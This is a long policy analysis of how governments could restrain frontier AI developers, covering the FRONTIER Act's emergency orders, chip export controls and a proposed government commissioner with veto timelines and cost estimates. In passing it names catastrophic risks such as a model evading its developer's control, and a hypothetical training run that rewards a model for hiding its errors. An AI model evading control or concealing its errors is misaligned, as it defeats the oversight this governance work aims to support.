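Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

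1. The model helps someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, with assistance that isn't publicly available.
2. It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now, even if the disaster itself is years away. A Secretary could use that reading to stop a model fairly early. A court might instead conclude that Congress meant an emergency, since the bill calls these orders emergency orders.

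The power has two stages. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time. A final order needs a written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons.

If the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, the developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide by 10 April, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The provisional order lapses on 15 April unless the Secretary has issued a final order. A final order issued that day would last until 14 July, and the Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, making a new finding each time.

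The developer could also ask the Secretary to lift the order and would get an answer within 14 days. The order would have to list the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them. Anthropic had no such list when it received Lutnick's letter.

### What the courts could review

The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could set it aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would stay in force during the challenge unless the court decided otherwise.

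No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. The Secretary could therefore stop a model for 45 days without ordinary court review by issuing a provisional order and letting it lapse. A second provisional order would need materially different facts.

The June controls lasted 18 days. If the Secretary had used a provisional order instead, it could have remained in force until 27 July. Anthropic would have had less access to the courts than its customer had in June, but it would have received the reasons for the order, the evidence and a hearing.

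The bill would also bar every other federal official, including the President, from restricting a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This might not have prevented the June controls, because the government cited national security in general terms and could argue that this was a different ground. Officials might find it easier to avoid the procedure by giving fewer reasons.

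A developer that broke an order would face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. That is small compared with Anthropic's purchase commitments for the year to September 2027, which average about $194 million a day. The criminal penalty is probably the stronger deterrent, because a manager who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

### Stopping a training run

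Because the emergency power covers "development", it seems to reach training. Instead of stopping the whole run, the Secretary could forbid only certain uses or people, or let the work continue once the developer had put specified safeguards in place. For example, an order could allow a run to resume once the company's monitoring covered every agent in it.

The bill's definitions leave some doubt about whether they cover a model still in training. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer whose new model had used only half that amount could argue that it was not yet a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has "initiated the training" of such a model, so the sponsors probably meant to cover unfinished models. Congress could easily remove the doubt by stating that the definition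 of a frontier model includes them.

The bill deals better with a developer that renames a stopped model or trains a close copy. The order also applies, unless it provides otherwise, to any model made by changing the original's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It also covers later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. A company could still start a separate model from scratch, and the Secretary would have to name that model in a new or amended order.

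The Secretary needs to know what is happening inside a company to use these powers. Developers that have more than $5 billion in revenue and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years would have to hire a government-licensed independent verification organisation. The organisation could see unredacted records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

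BaFin chose the commissioner who monitored the bank N26, whereas an AI developer would choose its own verifier from a list of licensed ones. A verifier known for referring its clients to the government might lose business. But a lenient verifier also takes a risk, because the government could revoke its licence and it would lose all its clients at once.

The verifiers would assess whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. Honest verifiers could easily disagree about that. The bill would also require large developers to publish and follow a risk framework, much as EDF has to write its strategic plan. A developer that broke its framework could face a fine, but the Secretary could issue an emergency order only if there was also an imminent catastrophic risk.

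Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that advocated independent verification, welcomed the bill but wanted to give the government more tools to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. The NRC's handling of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant supports this criticism. The agency held back its shutdown order when staff could not show that running the plant for a few more weeks would be dangerous. A Secretary who had to choose between doing nothing and declaring an emergency might hesitate in the same way.

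### The bill after the midterm elections

In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and said Congress could combine the bill with others for a possible floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 3 November, the Democrats won majorities in both chambers. Trahan has since been rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to her changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, citing Politico).

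Her version would override state AI laws only where they are weaker than the federal law. It would also require disclosure and audits when a developer uses AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement, so the government would learn more about development before release.

If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, short of the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto. Losing Obernolte could therefore hurt Trahan by more than one vote, because a bill with Republican backing would be harder for Trump to reject.

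Other proposals also focus on models rather than spending. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models. Rasser proposes a new agency to review the security of AI models, with emergency powers set out in law and safeguards against capture by the industry. He thinks the usual fear of capture is backwards, since the government had no such agency in June and acted on a private company's claim.

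### Control over chips

The table shows which decisions each of these powers reaches.

| Power | Status | Release or use of a model | Training | Chip contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House objection to wider access to Mythos | Informal, April 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | In force 12–30 June 2026 | Yes | Only by limiting foreign employees' access | No |
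| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | Informal, June–July 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| Federal review framework | Finished in August 2026, unpublished | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| FRONTIER Act emergency orders | Bill before Congress | Yes, including internal use | Probably | No |

The FRONTIER Act uses a company's spending only to decide which rules apply to the company. An emergency order has to identify a model and the acts that make the model dangerous, so the order would not cover a chip lease.

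The American government does control chip purchases by Chinese AI developers. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues cite. None had shipped by then. Because the seller needs a licence, the department can refuse Alibaba the chips for its next model without having anyone on Alibaba's board.

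Even this control has been hard to enforce. Chinese developers could rent restricted chips in data centres outside China until the department issued an interim rule on 16 November to address the loophole. A week later, the department put Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, on its trade blacklist. Megaspeed had been accused of helping provide restricted chips to China while it was a major Nvidia customer.

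Export law doesn't cover an ordinary lease between Amazon and Anthropic for chips in an American data centre. To block one the same way, the government would need a new law requiring suppliers to get a licence for very large domestic deals. Such a law would bind Amazon, Google and the other suppliers as well as the developers. Officials would also need to know much more about a developer's plans to decide which deals to refuse.

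## How a government commissioner at an AI developer could work

France has the clearest test for opposing a company's investments, Belgium has the shortest deadlines, and American bank examiners have some of the widest access to information. No official combines all three, and none of the leading proposals for overseeing AI developers would create one who does. But the existing rules are detailed enough to work out how such an official could operate at a frontier developer and roughly what a delay would cost.

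### The cases side by side

The table compares the main cases on the six parts of a veto.

| Case | Place in the company | Information | Decisions covered | Yardstick | Effect and time limit | Final decision and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDF | Government commissioner | Investment decisions | Investments | EDF's published plan | If confirmed, blocks a project until EDF revises the plan | Energy minister |
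| Belgian gas companies | Two board representatives without votes | Board meetings | Any board decision | General energy policy | Suspends a decision, which stands unless the minister annuls it within eight working days | Energy minister, then the courts |
| Sprint | One director, subject to government approval | Compliance with the security agreement | Equipment purchases, according to unnamed sources | None published | The government can refuse | The government |
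| U.S. Steel | One director, plus a golden share | Board business | Mainly closures and cuts | None in the charter | Nothing happens without written consent, and there is no deadline | The President or his designee, with little hope in court |
| American nuclear plants | At least two resident inspectors | Control room, tests and records | Running the reactor | Safety rules | Inspectors report, and the agency can order a shutdown | Senior NRC officials |
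| Large American banks | A permanent team, partly off-site | Any report or data | Risk management and, in serious cases, growth | Supervisory standards | Findings can stay open for years, and a formal action can cap growth | Federal Reserve |
| N26 | Special commissioner | Meetings, books and staff | New customers and some lending | Banking law | The commissioner reports, and BaFin limits growth | BaFin |
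| ByteDance's Beijing subsidiary | One of three directors | Board business | Investment plans, content and executive pay | None known | One vote, or a veto if the charter requires unanimity | The subsidiary's board |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six outside researchers | Agreed code, data and checkpoints | None | Four safety claims | Public reports, with no power to delay | OpenAI |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | No official inside | Company reports and outside verifiers | Developing, releasing or using a model | Imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 45 days at first, then 90 days at a time | Commerce Secretary, then a federal court |

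In nearly every case, the person closest to the company doesn't make the final decision. EDF's commissioner needs a decision from the minister, a resident inspector needs one from her managers, and N26's commissioner left the growth limit to BaFin. At U.S. Steel, President Trump gave one official the board seat and another the power to consent. Only ByteDance's state director votes on the company's plans himself. This separation is useful because a company gains less from befriending an official who can't approve its plans alone.

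These arrangements differ most in the standards governments apply. EDF's commissioner must base an objection on a published commitment, while U.S. Steel and ByteDance have to guess what the government will accept. Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners know a great deal about the companies they watch but focus mainly on how those companies operate, and only bank supervisors have also limited growth.

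There is no public record of a government using any of these powers to formally block a specific investment. People designing a commissioner's role at an AI developer can therefore draw on existing government rules but have little experience of their use to learn from.

### Existing proposals for AI developers

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Wills argues that public officials should supervise developers much as they supervise banks. He defines supervision as strong rights to gather information, combined with discretion in acting on it. A law would ban certain activities, such as training a frontier model with more than a set amount of compute, unless the developer accepted supervision. The developer would then report regularly on its activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could request more information,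 observe internal meetings and interview employees at any level.

Wills expects supervisors to start gently, by spreading good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. Revoking a licence would stop a developer from training its next large model, so supervisors would have some power over development as well as release. But he doesn't propose a procedure for refusing a particular chip contract.

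The full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, sets three conditions for using supervision: no other approach can achieve the aim, the aim matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could work. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three. The last condition is the hardest to establish, because supervisors can have information and discretion and still act too late, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank.

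In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers, not particular models or uses. A commissioner would need a law of this kind because she would be responsible for a company, and when it leases chips for 2028, she and the company might not know which model will run on them.

Leicht also wants to monitor the company as a whole, but he would send independent evaluators instead of officials. Besides his worry about the state reaching into private firms, he has three practical reasons. The government has too few people with the right skills. Several departments are competing to run AI policy, so expertise built up in one could be wasted if another wins. And evaluators already know the developers' staff, whereas he expects employees to stop talking in an internal chat channel if NSA officials joined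 it.

Leicht's point about skills is strong today, but a bigger budget could weaken it within a few years. His point about candour would probably hold for longer, because an engineer has more to fear from an official who can delay her project. Leicht admits evaluators can also grow too close to a company. He thinks they could be tougher once the government required developers to admit them, but he accepts that the government would then need some expertise to oversee the evaluators.

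In *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, propose setting thresholds above which developers' use of AI to automate AI research would pose severe risks. If companies crossed one, the government would give them incentives to move people and compute from the riskiest research to spreading existing AI through the economy, or to work that makes further automation safer. Fist and Khan argue that this could even speed up progress in other fields. They aren't sure that slowing down will be necessary, and mostly want the government to prepare for it.

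These proposals differ from the EDF design. Wills would license developers, Leicht would have outsiders watch them, and Fist and Khan would change their incentives. An EDF-style commissioner would instead check individual investments against a written plan and suspend any that conflicted with it until a superior decided.

### Decisions the developer would report

The design below applies the EDF model to an AI developer. Its sums, deadlines and commitments are invented to show how the parts fit together, and a real law would need better-researched ones.

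The law could cover only the largest developers, using the revenue and spending thresholds that the FRONTIER Act sets for its heaviest duties. They would have to notify the commissioner before they did any of the following:

1. Signed a purchase, lease or cloud contract that committed them to more than $1 billion, counting linked contracts and extensions together.
2. Started a training run above a set amount of compute, or made a major change to one, such as adding a new family of practice tasks.
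3. Used a new model for the first time to help build its successor.

The contract rule refers to commitments because a rule about capital expenditure would miss much of what a developer spends on compute. It counts linked contracts together so that a company can't avoid the rule by splitting a $3 billion lease into four smaller ones. The developer would also report each month how it divided its compute between customers, research and safety work, but the commissioner couldn't object to the division because it changes too often for anyone to approve each change.

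The law should also say that a developer needs no approval to spend less. Otherwise a government that wants growth could use the commissioner to stop a developer from slowing down, much as U.S. Steel's charter stops the company from cutting its investment.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a later piece by Fist, Khan and colleagues, offers five tests for any intervention, two of which apply to this list. An intervention should target only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. A hold on a dangerous training run can pass both tests, but a hold on a chip contract does much worse because the same chips would serve customers. The commissioner should therefore be able to oppose a contract only if the developer has promised in its plan not to expand until it meets some safety condition.

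The commissioner would attend meetings of the board and its safety committee without a vote, and receive the papers when the directors do. If the company hid a contract from her, the period for objecting would start only when she learned of it, as in Belgium. U.S. Steel's charter makes unapproved actions void, but that could punish a chip supplier who knew nothing about the breach. Fining the developer and making every large contract conditional on the commissioner's review would be fairer. Some of Anthropic's contracts are already conditional on regulatory approval.

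### A safety plan that someone can check

The developer would write a safety plan, and a government agency would decide whether to approve it. The developer would then publish it, leaving out business secrets and anything that would help an attacker. An invented developer might commit itself as follows:

- It will not start a training run above a stated size until its monitoring covers every AI agent involved.
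- It will not contract for more than 5 gigawatts of computing capacity until outside evaluators confirm that its safeguards work at their present scale.
- It will not let a new model work on its successor until the model has passed a named set of tests.

An outsider could check each of these. A promise to "take safety seriously as we grow" would be useless to the commissioner because, like EDF's wish to invest in hydrogen, it is too vague to check.

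AI developers know less about their future than electricity companies do, so the plan needs room for uncertainty. The energy bill before the Assemblée nationale in 2015 handled a similar problem by requiring high and low options, based on different assumptions, for the second five years of the government's own energy programme. It also allowed a simplified revision for changes that left the programme's overall balance intact. An AI safety plan might make firm commitments for six months and give two scenarios for the next eighteen months.

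The agency would have to work much faster than the French ministry, which took six months to approve EDF's plan. It could have thirty days to approve a new version of a developer's plan, and the old version would stay in force until then. If the agency took longer, the developer might have to follow commitments about models it no longer used.

The plan could also specify what happens to compute left idle by an objection. EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2020* notes that the company's plan must include support for employees when it closes nuclear or thermal power stations. A developer could similarly state in advance whether it would reassign the chips from a stopped training run to serving customers or to safety research. This would achieve part of what Fist and Khan want without a separate system of incentives.

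However, self-written plans have a serious drawback, because a careful developer that makes ten strict promises gives the commissioner more grounds to object than a careless one that makes two. Fist and colleagues warn against policies that put more cautious companies at a disadvantage. The government would therefore need to set a minimum that every plan had to meet, just as EDF's plan has to fit the national energy programme. The American review framework can't serve as that minimum while it stays secret.

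Independent experts could comment on the minimum before it took effect. In the energy programme, the 2015 bill gave that task to a committee of fewer than ten unpaid experts who could not hold interests in energy companies. Such a committee would be harder to fill for AI, because many people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that make them.

### What an objection would have to prove

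Suppose the hypothetical developer has contracted for 4.8 gigawatts and wants to order another $20 billion of chips, which would add half a gigawatt. The order would take it past the 5-gigawatt limit in its plan, and the evaluators haven't yet confirmed that its safeguards work. The commissioner could object in writing, naming the commitment and explaining why the order would break it.

The developer would have to show that it had met its own condition. The commissioner wouldn't have to show that the chips were likely to cause a disaster, so she would avoid the trouble the NRC had at Davis-Besse in defending an exact deadline. The harder argument, about whether 5 gigawatts was a sensible limit, would have taken place when the agency approved the plan, before $20 billion depended on it.

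Duflot and colleagues wanted to oblige EDF's commissioner to oppose every incompatible investment. Such a rule makes the commissioner's job easier but can produce silly results. If an AI developer were going to exceed its limit by 1 per cent for a week, an objection would waste time. An AI commissioner would do better with some discretion, provided that she had to record her reasons whenever she let a breach pass. The agency could publish those reasons a year later, so that even a commissioner under pressure from a minister would have to put her name to an explanation.

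### Forty days for a contract

The timetable for the chip order would run like this:

1. On 3 May, the developer sends the commissioner the complete papers.
2. She has until 13 May to object. If she says nothing, the developer may sign.
3. If she objects, the head of the agency has until 12 June to confirm the objection, lift it or attach conditions.
4. If he says nothing, the objection lapses and the developer may sign.

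The longest hold without a decision is therefore 40 days, compared with about two and a half weeks in Belgium. The extra time would let the agency ask the evaluators for their evidence. A supplier could still keep an offer open for 40 days, and the developer could ask for this when it negotiates the contract.

Silence counts as consent at both stages, so a slow agency can't block a project by ignoring it. But an agency with too few staff would approve projects by default, and a developer could exploit this by submitting several large contracts just before a holiday. The law could let the agency review a company's large contracts one at a time, with each deadline starting only after the previous case ended.

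Forty days would be far too long to wait when a training run was already going wrong, so the commissioner could order a 72-hour pause of a run, and the agency head would have ten days to decide whether to extend it. The developer could use the chips for something else in the meantime. A short pause would also do less harm if it turned out to be a mistake, which matters because the commissioner would often have to act on unclear evidence from a run still in progress.

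### Confirmation and appeal

The head of the agency should confirm an objection in writing and give reasons. He could also attach conditions, such as letting the developer order half the chips now and the rest after the evaluators finish. If he confirmed the objection outright, the developer could meet its commitment or propose a new plan, as EDF can. Once the developer met the commitment, the agency would have 14 days to lift the objection.

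Giving this decision to an agency head instead of a president would make it harder to settle a case in a private phone call, as U.S. Steel's chief executive can. But a president who can dismiss the agency head can still tell him what to do, and American courts may not let Congress prevent such a dismissal. Written reasons tied to a published plan would at least make an improper decision easier to recognise. This also partly meets another of Fist and colleagues' tests, which is to avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

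A developer that lost could appeal to a court, which would have 30 days to rule. The judges would decide whether the order broke the plan and whether the agency had followed the procedure. These are ordinary questions for a court, and the judges could answer them without deciding whether a model was dangerous. They could hear trade secrets and classified evidence in private. The objection would stay in force during the appeal unless the court suspended it, because a developer that signed in the meantime might be unable to cancel.

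With an appeal, the total delay could reach about ten weeks. By then a supplier might have sold the chips to someone else, and the developer wouldn't get them back by winning in court. The state could compensate the developer for an unlawful hold, but the money should come from the general budget, because an agency that had to pay from its own budget might never dare to object to a large contract.

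### Staff, pay and rotation

One commissioner can't read everything a developer produces, so she would need a team. A team of 15, slightly larger than the New York Fed's average team at a big bank, might include engineers who understand training runs, security specialists, and a few people who understand cloud contracts. Several members should work across all the developers to compare how they handle the same problem. A corrosion specialist at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant might have recognised what the resident inspector missed, and a commissioner's team without the right specialist could similarly miss what an unusual training record means.

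Some of the team could work remotely. Most of the records are electronic, and remote staff would find it easier to stay independent of the company. But the engineers should probably examine a model's weights only on the company's premises, so that nobody has to make another copy.

Pay would be a problem. Wills notes that governments often refuse to match industry salaries, but thinks they can attract talented people by offering public service and real authority. That is more plausible for a commissioner who can delay a $20 billion order than for an analyst who writes reports about it. Such an offer probably wouldn't be enough to keep the engineers, whom developers could hire away for several times a government salary.

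Even with generous pay, the team would cost little compared with the spending it oversees. With five developers, 15 staff at each and an average annual cost of $500,000 a person, the system would cost $37.5 million a year. That is almost four times the current budget of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, but less than five hours' worth of Anthropic's purchase commitments for the year to September 2027. The developers could pay through a levy, as N26 paid for its special commissioner, provided the agency set the amount.

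The commissioner could serve for three years at one developer and then move. Nuclear inspectors and the heads of bank examination teams have longer limits, but a developer's methods change quickly, so her knowledge of its older systems would lose value sooner. After leaving the agency, she would have to wait two years before joining a developer or one of its suppliers. The agency should keep paying her for those two years, since few good engineers would accept going that long without pay. These rules would limit regulatory capture but wouldn't prevent it.

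### Secrets and an end date

Wills warns that supervisors' access to company information would make them a target for hackers. A commissioner would also know about some of the world's largest contracts before investors did. If she learned that a developer was about to order $20 billion of chips, she could profit by buying the supplier's shares. She and her team would have to give up shares in developers, chipmakers and cloud companies before starting work.

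The team would use the developer's own systems to read sensitive documents and would take away only what it needed for an objection. Managers would have to use systems that the team could search when discussing covered decisions, although this would not stop them from talking privately in person. Employees could contact the commissioner without telling the company, as nuclear workers can with a resident inspector. By contrast, Apollo's researchers at OpenAI have to involve the company first.

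The public should know how often the commissioner uses her power, even if her work is otherwise secret. The agency could publish quarterly counts of notices, objections and confirmations at each developer. EDF's commissioner has left no such record, so outsiders can't tell whether she has had influence or done little.

The law should also expire after five years unless the legislature renews it, so that the power to stop investment in AI doesn't last merely out of habit. *Les commissaires du Gouvernement dans les entreprises* (2015), a study by the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, found that government commissioners appeared in French companies in the first half of the twentieth century without any general law to govern them, and that they often stayed on out of habit.

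### Two weaker alternatives

An official who only reports would need far fewer powers and procedures. She would learn of the $20 billion order on 3 May and tell the agency, and the developer could sign on schedule. Because chips can take 12 to 18 months to arrive, the government would still have time to respond before the developer used them. But it would need some other legal power to act, and by then the developer might owe the supplier the money whether or not it used the chips.

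Congress is already considering reporting duties. According to Fist and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill from June 2026, would cover models that a company uses only internally, including those that have shown, unprompted, that they can substantially speed up AI research. The government would not learn about chip orders from these reports. Requiring developers to report large compute contracts as well would add little burden and would provide the information needed to decide whether a veto is worth having.

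Leicht's evaluators would be more useful during training. Suppose an evaluator sees on a Thursday that a run starting on Monday will reward a model for hiding its errors. She calls her contact in the government, who calls the developer's chief executive. This could work within hours and without a new law, because developers have mostly given way when the White House has objected. Leicht calls that objectionable and would prefer legislation, but he doubts that Congress will act in time.

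The developer would have no published test, no deadline for an answer and nobody to appeal to. Anthropic faced much the same situation in June over Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The run would go ahead if the official did not answer the phone.

A commissioner, who can stop a contract or a training run, could work with an evaluator, who understands the models better and may hear more from the staff. In the hypothetical plan, the developer can't exceed 5 gigawatts until outside evaluators have confirmed that its safeguards work. The commissioner then only has to check whether the evaluators have confirmed this, and the evaluators don't need any power over the company's money.

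### What a 40-day delay would cost

Suppose the developer in the invented example has already raised the $20 billion and pays 8 per cent a year for it. If the commissioner and the agency hold the order for the full 40 days, the financing costs:

$20 billion × 0.08 × 40/365 ≈ $175 million

The delay is worth it if it reduces the probability of the harm by more than the cost of the delay divided by the cost of the harm.

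| Cost of the harm | Reduction in probability needed to break even | For example |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 17.5 percentage points | From 20 per cent to 2.5 per cent |
| $100 billion | 0.175 percentage points | From 1 per cent to 0.825 per cent |

The FRONTIER Act counts property damage as catastrophic starting at about $1 billion. Delaying one chip order would rarely reduce the risk of a $1 billion harm by 17.5 points, so on these figures the commissioner should not hold up large contracts to prevent it. For a $100 billion harm, a reduction of less than a fifth of a percentage point would be enough. But nobody can measure the risk from an AI developer that precisely, so her supporters and critics would have no way to settle whether a delay had been worth its cost.

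False alarms add to the cost. If the commissioner holds up ten orders of this size and only one is dangerous, the financing costs $1.75 billion. The delays would then cost more than they saved even if they prevented a $1 billion harm that was certain to happen. To break even on a $100 billion harm, the ten delays together would have to reduce its probability by 1.75 percentage points.

The $175 million could also be too high, because it assumes the developer has to pay for the whole $20 billion while it waits. Anthropic pays for much of its compute only as it receives or uses the capacity, and a company with such a contract might pay almost nothing extra for a delay before signing. It would worry more about losing its place in the queue for chips.

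The sum also leaves out lost revenue, which could be much larger than the financing cost. If the chips would have brought in $10 billion a year, starting 40 days late would postpone about $1.1 billion in sales, and some customers might switch to a competitor permanently. Competitors might also buy the chips, and if they were less careful than the developer, the delay could increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

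The calculation also leaves out deaths, which the FRONTIER Act counts along with property damage. If a government put a monetary value on those lives, as regulators do when they weigh the cost of a safety rule, a delay would need a smaller reduction in risk to break even.

Finally, the calculation includes only delays that happen. A developer that expects an objection may finish its safety tests before it orders the chips, which gives the public the benefit without a delay. A single hold that costs one company $175 million could persuade others to do the same.

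## Where the comparison with regulated operators fails

A commissioner at an electricity company monitors a few large plants that take years to build and can't be moved abroad. An AI developer rents much of its computing capacity, keeps improving its software and may finish several models while officials are still approving a plan. Careful drafting of the rules can deal with much of the difference in speed, most of the constitutional objections and part of the staffing problem, but it can't supply an accepted measure of risk, bind foreign rivals or make the state a neutral party.

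### Counting chips and measuring danger

EDF's commissioner can check whether a coal plant closed on the promised date, but a monitor reviewing an AI developer's chip order has no comparable way to link it to the harm a future model might do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises governments not to rely on training compute alone, partly because compute doesn't reflect how companies distribute a model or who adopts it.

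A developer can also stay below a limit on training and still get a very capable model. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists several ways, such as fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones, or spending more compute on inference (running a finished model). None of the compute thresholds it reviews attaches a duty to inference.

Access to the company helps less than one might hope. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risks of automated AI research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR then studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic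 no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Outsiders can't check that estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing it risked giving others a roadmap for going faster. A commissioner who published detailed reasons for an objection could run the same risk.

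The best reply is that regulators often limit something they can count because they can't measure the danger itself. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute as an indirect measure that officials can use early, and recommends that a panel of experts revise the limits regularly. The Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's assets, although a bank's size is a poor measure of how it treats customers. EDF's commissioner doesn't measure danger either; she only compares an investment with a plan.

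This makes the commissioner's job possible, but whoever approves the plan must still judge whether its limits improve safety. In the invented example of a 5-gigawatt limit, nobody could show that 5 was safer than 8. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy recommend certifying a company's processes and monitoring it continuously, because a model can change soon after a test. A commitment to monitor every AI agent fits that advice much better than a limit in gigawatts.

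### Better algorithms in place of chips

An electricity company that loses a power station loses its output. An AI developer can make up for missing chips over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, better software offsets a blocked doubling of compute after:

12 × ln 2 / ln *g* months

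At a factor of 3, that takes 7.6 months. At a factor of 6, it takes 4.6.

The first factor rounds up a result from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), whose data end in 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), that study found that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

The factor of 6 comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which put 179 models on a single scale of capability. Within families of models that share a training recipe, capability rose 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Better software added 0.297 units a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The 0.168 is the weak point because it rests on three families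 of Meta's Llama models. One family implied a factor of 4 and another a factor of 20, and the whole range ran from 1 to 50.

Other estimates differ even more, partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a factor of only 1.6 when data and model size stay fixed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, has published much higher figures. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the most efficient models that match a level others have already reached. In a newsletter for the research organisation Epoch AI, Anson Ho guesses a factor of 10 and admits that his answer might change from one day to the next.

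| Estimate | Yearly fall in the compute needed | Months to offset a blocked doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | 17.7 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | About 2.7 times | 8.4 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times (range 1 to 50) | 4.6 (from 2.1 to never) |
| Epoch AI | 10 times (80 per cent interval 2 to 50) | 3.6 (from 2.1 to 12) |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 3 |

The last column also shows how long a veto delays a developer. If software improves steadily, a developer that never gets its doubling stays that many months behind where it would have been. Stopping all growth in compute would have a larger effect. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If software improves threefold a year, the combined growth is fifteenfold, and stopping compute growth would leave only the threefold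 improvement from software. On a logarithmic scale, progress would continue at about 40 per cent of its former speed, or 53 per cent if software improves sixfold.

Compute probably matters most for the best models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models and found that compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. The top model's training compute grew almost 5,000-fold over the period studied, while software advances shared across the industry were equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Software mattered much more below the frontier, where the compute that major developers needed to reach one modest score fell by a factor of 50. A veto over large contracts could therefore delay the first model with a dangerous ability, but it would do much less to stop others from reproducing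 that ability later. However, the data end in March 2025, and the main result is based on one benchmark.

Software progress may also depend on chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains to a few changes that help more as models get larger, so a limit on compute might slow software progress too. Ho finds this suggestive but points out that the study extrapolates from small experiments to models that use 100,000 times more compute.

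Anthropic's recent acceleration is less encouraging for a veto. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it, and attributed about 80 per cent of it to the use of AI in research. That estimate is also very uncertain, but it suggests that a developer could speed up without signing an unusually large contract.

A fixed limit also loosens as software improves. After six months, 5 gigawatts could do roughly what 8.7 gigawatts did at the start if efficiency triples each year, or what 12.2 gigawatts did if efficiency grows sixfold each year. The agency could lower the limit whenever it renewed the plan, but the developer would then have to switch off chips that it was still paying for. Conditions such as passing a safety test wouldn't loosen as software improved, though the tests would need updating.

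### One pool of chips for customers and research

A commissioner who opposes a coal plant knows that it would burn coal. A monitor reviewing a purchase of AI chips can't tell from the chips how they will be used, because the same chips can train a model one week and answer customers' questions the next. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference.

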